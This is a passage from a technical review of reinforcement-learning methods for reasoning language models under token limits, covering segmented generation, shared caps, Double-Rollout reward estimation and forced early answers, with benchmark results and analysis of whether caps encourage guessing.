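Starting from Qwen2.5-32B, T-PPO reached 62% on AIME 2024, compared with 60% for VAPO, an earlier variant of PPO, and 50% for DAPO. It matched PPO with 20,000-token responses in 60% less time. Responses also ended up longer than under ordinary PPO, so the 8,000-token window did not train the model to be brief. Fan and colleagues did not vary the critic's accuracy, so it is unclear how much error the method can tolerate. The collapses that Zhou and colleagues saw with PPO suggest that it may not tolerate much.

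A trainer can also use predictions to stop a response early. In ESPO, a method covered in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, the trainer computes a running score from the model's token probabilities and stops the response when the score crosses a threshold based on the critic's prediction. It then scores the unfinished response as a failure, with no way to check whether the response would have recovered.

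### Generating long responses in segments

Pausing a response requires no critic if the trainer waits for the real outcome. The Kimi k1.5 team stored unfinished responses and resumed them in later steps, which made training with 128K tokens practical. Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the published description of this method too sparse to reproduce and developed their own version in *UloRL*.

UloRL divides a limit of 128K tokens into eight segments of 16K. At each step, the model adds up to one segment to every response. Finished responses go into the update with their actual reward, and the model continues the rest in the next step. With a limit of 64K, a training step took 1,240 seconds when the model generated responses in one piece, 774 seconds with two segments and 601 seconds with four, which is 2.06 times as fast as in one piece. The time saved comes from less waiting, since the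 model still writes every token.

A long response then contains text from several versions of the model, because the model changes between segments. PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability under the model that wrote it. Du and colleagues tried both tracking the separate versions and treating the whole response as if the current model had written it. The second approach is less accurate in principle but gave better results with limits of 4K, 32K and 64K. At 4K, it closely matched training without segments.

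UloRL still has to score responses that reach the final limit, and it gives them zero reward. Du and colleagues report that excluding them instead made responses grow longer rapidly, which fits the controlled comparisons. They also report that *DAPO*'s graded penalty did about as well as zero reward.

Segments help mainly by making a high length limit practical. Du and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, which initially scored 70.9% on AIME 2025, under four limits. It reached 73.5% with a limit of 32K, 79.9% with 64K, 81.6% with 96K and 82.8% with 128K. Most of the improvement was achieved with the 64K limit, which Du and colleagues use as an example of a length that 80% of a batch might fit within.

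### Several problems under one cap

A length cap that is too low can remove the training signal. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma describes a first run in which a 256-token cap cut off every response before it gave a complete answer. All the rewards were the same, so the model learned nothing. In a later version with a 1,024-token cap, only about 3% of responses hit the cap and training worked.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Batched Contextual Reinforcement II*, put three problems in one prompt and have the model solve them in order under a tight shared cap of 8,000 tokens. In this method, called Concurrent Constraint Reinforcement, the accuracy reward is the fraction of the three problems the model answers correctly, so an unfinished problem counts as wrong but earlier correct answers still earn credit.

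Suppose four responses to the same three problems all hit the cap, after 0, 1, 2 and 1 right answers. Their rewards are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Subtracting the average leaves −1/3, 0, +1/3 and 0, so the rewards still distinguish better responses from worse ones. This signal disappears if all four get the same number right, such as when none gets past the first problem.

Excluding the response would undo this benefit by discarding its credit. But if the response is kept, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so two good answers can also reinforce aimless text that the model was writing when it hit the cap.

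The table compares the method with ordinary GRPO, which used one problem per response and a cap of 32K.

| Model size | Tokens per step, GRPO | Tokens per step, shared cap | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 975,464 | 174,957 | 82.1% |
| 8 billion | 793,832 | 165,788 | 79.1% |

When the models then solved one problem at a time, average accuracy over nine mathematics tests was 77.7% for the smaller model, up from 75.3% before training, and 69.7% for the larger one, up from 68.8%. Their responses were also 22% and 24% shorter, respectively. But these accuracy figures compare the trained models with the same models before training, not with the GRPO runs in the table. GRPO used more tokens and might have gained more accuracy from them. Yang, Ma and colleagues note that the total compute needed to reach a given accuracy is a separate question.

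The method leaves the missing outcome unknown and introduces another incentive to be brief. Suppose another 1,000 tokens would raise the chance of solving the first problem from 60% to 80%, but would leave no room for a third problem that the model has a 50% chance of solving. Using those tokens changes the expected reward by (0.2 − 0.5)/3 = −0.1, so the model does better by moving on. This could teach it to answer the first problem prematurely. The test averages show no overall harm. The 8-billion-parameter model fell from 66.7% to 60.0% on AIME 2025, but this is a difference of only two problems out of 30.

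### Replacing the last tenth of the reasoning

To find out whether a response's reasoning supports its answer, a trainer can remove the ending and let the model write it again. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026), in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, build NVIDIA's training method around this idea:

1. The model writes 16 responses to each problem.
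2. The trainer keeps the first 90% of the reasoning in each response and removes the rest, including the answer.
3. The model writes eight new endings from that point. Each may use a tenth of the original reasoning length plus an allowance of 1,000 tokens for mathematics or 4,000 for programming.
4. The average score of the eight endings replaces the response's original reward.

The example below uses four responses to one problem, two of them right.

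| Original answer | Right endings | GRPO advantage | Double-Rollout advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8 of 8 | +1.00 | +1.24 |
| Right | 3 of 8 | +1.00 | −0.41 |
| Wrong | 6 of 8 | −1.00 | +0.58 |
| Wrong | 0 of 8 | −1.00 | −1.40 |

The second response reached the right answer, but most of its new endings failed, so training now discourages it. The third made a late mistake after mostly sound work. Since its advantage is now positive, the trainer replaces its original ending with one of the correct new ones to avoid reinforcing the wrong answer. Qian and colleagues don't replace the endings of responses like the second, because they want to discourage premature guessing.

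The extra endings roughly double the number of tokens generated. For example, after 20,000 tokens of reasoning, the eight endings of a mathematics response can use up to 8 × (2,000 + 1,000) = 24,000 tokens. But because the endings are short and run in parallel, they use the hardware more efficiently than the original response.

The main results come from Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, trained on the *DAPO* problems. Scores are percentages.

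| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.0 | 88.3 | 89.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses per problem | 91.7 | 89.2 | 91.5 |
| GRPO, 128 responses per problem | 90.8 | 89.0 | 91.9 |
| Double-Rollout | 92.1 | 93.8 | 95.4 |

Extra sampling alone doesn't explain the improvement. In the third row, GRPO gets as many full responses per problem as Double-Rollout has endings, using eight times the usual compute per step, and gains almost nothing.

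The benefit was less consistent elsewhere. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, the method scored 90.0% on AIME 2026, against 89.0% for ordinary GRPO. After training on programming problems, it beat GRPO by more than two points on LiveCodeBench v5 with both models, but on v6 it led by 1.3 points with one model and trailed by 0.2 with the other. Qian and colleagues picked each run's best version by its scores on these same tests, which makes every method look better than it would on new problems.

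They then varied the cut point and the number of endings for the Nemotron model. The table gives the average of the three AIME scores.

| Reasoning kept, with 8 endings | Average score | Number of endings, with 90% kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.3 | 1 (treated as GRPO) | 90.8 |
| 75% | 92.6 | 2 | 92.9 |
| 90% | 93.8 | 4 | 92.8 |
| 99% | 91.4 | 8 | 93.8 |
| | | 16 | 93.2 |

Keeping a quarter of the reasoning or less left the model worse than before training. With so little text, the new endings mainly measure how hard the problem is. When 99% is kept, the text often already includes the answer, so almost every ending repeats it. Using two endings gave about two-thirds of the improvement over GRPO.

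A trainer could use the same technique on cut-off responses by generating several endings from the cap and using their average score as the reward. This would estimate eventual success directly, and the good result at 50% suggests that the response need not be nearly complete. The difficulty is the amount of compute required. Double-Rollout limits the new endings based on the known length of each original response, but a cut-off response may need another 500 tokens or another 50,000. A trainer could reduce the compute by continuing only a random few, as Hu and colleagues do in *DUET*.

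### Lucky guesses among short right answers

Before training, Qian and colleagues used new endings to measure how often correct answers depend on luck. They collected responses from the same two models, kept the first 90% of the reasoning and had the models finish the responses again. For short correct responses to hard problems, only 74% of the new endings were correct on average. The shorter the response, the more often the new endings disagreed with the original answer, whether that answer was correct or incorrect.

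They take this as evidence that the models were guessing from inconclusive reasoning. If so, this affects any rule that favours brevity, because the short correct answers it rewards most are also the most likely to be lucky guesses.

Another possible explanation, besides guessing, is that the model has a sound plan but faces a difficult last step, which it gets right three times out of four. Keeping only the correct responses would then select those where that step went well. The 74% average could also come from two very different groups, with most responses always succeeding and the rest nearly always failing.

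Response length can produce the same pattern without any guessing. A long response may state its answer halfway through and the rest may be checking, so the first 90% contains the answer, whereas a short response may not reach its answer until the last tenth. Sorting the responses by whether the retained text already stated an answer would help separate these explanations.

Training with a bonus for short responses gives further indirect evidence. In Double-Rollout, a response qualifies for this bonus only if its new endings succeed often enough to give it a positive advantage. Even with a very large bonus, none of the trained models averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens per AIME problem. Under GRPO with a length penalty, responses shrank below 15,000 tokens and accuracy fell. One would expect this difference if much of the shortening under GRPO came from unreliable short answers. But the GRPO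 runs penalised long correct answers, while Double-Rollout only raised the rewards of short ones, which may also have contributed to the difference.

None of this shows that a token cap causes guessing. Qian and colleagues cut responses that had already finished, and they did not compare models trained under different caps.

### Forcing an answer at the limit

A less compute-intensive way to give a cut-off response an outcome is to end its reasoning at the cap and make the model answer immediately. Several studies of models that have finished training measure how much answering early lowers accuracy and how well the early answer reflects the reasoning so far.

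Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, stopped models at points between 10% and 90% of their full reasoning on mathematics and programming problems and forced them to answer. Accuracy generally rose with later stops. After an early stop on a hard problem, models often kept reasoning in the answer itself, which could be up to ten times its usual length. When the researchers also forced the format of the answer, models reasoned in code comments instead.

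Wu, Miroyan and colleagues also asked models to hurry without forcing them to stop. On hard problems, some models stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The researchers call this "panic". When they asked Qwen3-8B to hurry on AIME problems, panic occurred in 3.8% of cases with its normal style of reasoning and in 13.1% when the prompt also asked for very terse reasoning. These are clear cases of premature answers, but they resulted from an instruction rather than from training under a cap.

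Forced answers can also underestimate how well a model would have done if it had finished reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 65.5% when the models had to answer after 500 tokens, 71.7% after 1,500 and 76.9% with no early stop. The 1,500-token limit interrupted the reasoning on a little over 40% of the questions, and accuracy on those was 56.4%. The limit didn't affect the other questions, so the models would probably have scored 11 or 12 points higher on the interrupted ones if they had finished.

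A separate model called Jev, which chooses among given options without writing any reasoning, read the unfinished text for the same interrupted questions and scored 64.8%. Some of its lead reflects its own knowledge, since it also did much better than the reasoning models when there was no reasoning to read. Still, a forced answer depends on both the incomplete work and how well the model can draw a conclusion from it. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) even found that, for a given number of tokens, skipping the reasoning phase gave better results than starting it and forcing an answer at the limit.

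More reasoning may not correct an early wrong answer. *Selective Reasoning for Typed Decision Models* (2026) tests this on 768 questions, using a system that stops the reasoning once it accepts an intermediate answer. The system stopped early on 369 questions and was wrong on 25 of them. When the model continued from the same text, it corrected only two of those errors. However, this system stopped only when an intermediate answer met its criteria, whereas a length cap stops a response regardless of its progress.

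### Training on forced answers

If the trainer forces an answer at the cap and scores it, an unfinished response's expected reward is the probability that the forced answer is right. The model then gains nothing by learning to guess just before the cap, because the trainer forces a guess anyway. But training still optimizes for success within the cap. In the earlier comparison of answering styles, full reasoning with a forced answer would score the same as reasoning with a late guess, and both would score below brief answers.

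Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Chain of Thoughts via Elastic Reasoning*, trained DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview this way, with at most 1,000 tokens for reasoning and another 1,000 for the solution. In later tests without such a tight limit, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 41.0% to 35.0%, and its responses were 32% shorter. In *ThinkPrune*, the same starting model lost a similar seven points when training went straight to a 2,000-token cap with zero reward for cut-off responses. The training problems and test settings differed, but these results give no sign that forcing an answer prevents most of the loss.

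Similar training did not reduce the accuracy of DeepCoder, a stronger programming model, when it had no tight token limit. It scored 58.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 58.1% before training, while its average response shrank from 17,815 tokens to 11,145. Training had a much larger effect on forced answers. The original model scored below 10% with fewer than 4,000 tokens, while the trained one scored 37.3% with 2,000. Xu and colleagues also combined one model's reasoning with another's solution on AIME and found that training had improved the solution stage more than the reasoning, so the model had learned to make better use of unfinished reasoning.

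*Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces AnytimeReasoner, a method that forces answers at several points in a response. The model reasons for up to 8,000 tokens and then gives short answers based on the first 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. The reward at each point is the share of correct answers. If those shares are 0, 0.5, 1 and 1 and all points have equal weight, the whole response earns 0.625. Text after 6,000 tokens can affect only the last reward, so the method gives most credit to the reasoning that first led to the answer.

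At every tested length up to 8,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did better when trained with rewards for early answers than with GRPO that gave unfinished reasoning zero reward. The early rewards therefore did not make the model worse at using the full 8,000 tokens. In a separate comparison, adding the intermediate rewards made the reasoning shorter and more accurate than under GRPO. But the main tests stopped at the training cap, so they could miss a drop in how often the model succeeds when it can continue past the cap.

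AnytimeReasoner also did better than GRPO when it counted only the answers at 8,000 tokens. Qi and colleagues attribute that gain to a less noisy baseline and to training the answering step separately, with forced answers at all four lengths. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of replacing a zero at the cap with a forced answer.

There is little direct evidence on whether an ordinary cap teaches models to guess. Researchers have forced trained models to answer early and have rewarded early answers during training, but they do not appear to have tested whether zero reward at a cap produces unsupported answers by itself. To test this with Double-Rollout's measurement, a researcher could train two copies of a model on the same problems, one under a tight cap and one under a loose cap, and then regenerate the last tenth of the reasoning behind their right answers. If the tight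 cap teaches guessing, the model trained under it should reach the right answer again less often, even when the comparison is limited to the same problems and to responses that had not stated an answer before the point where regeneration began.
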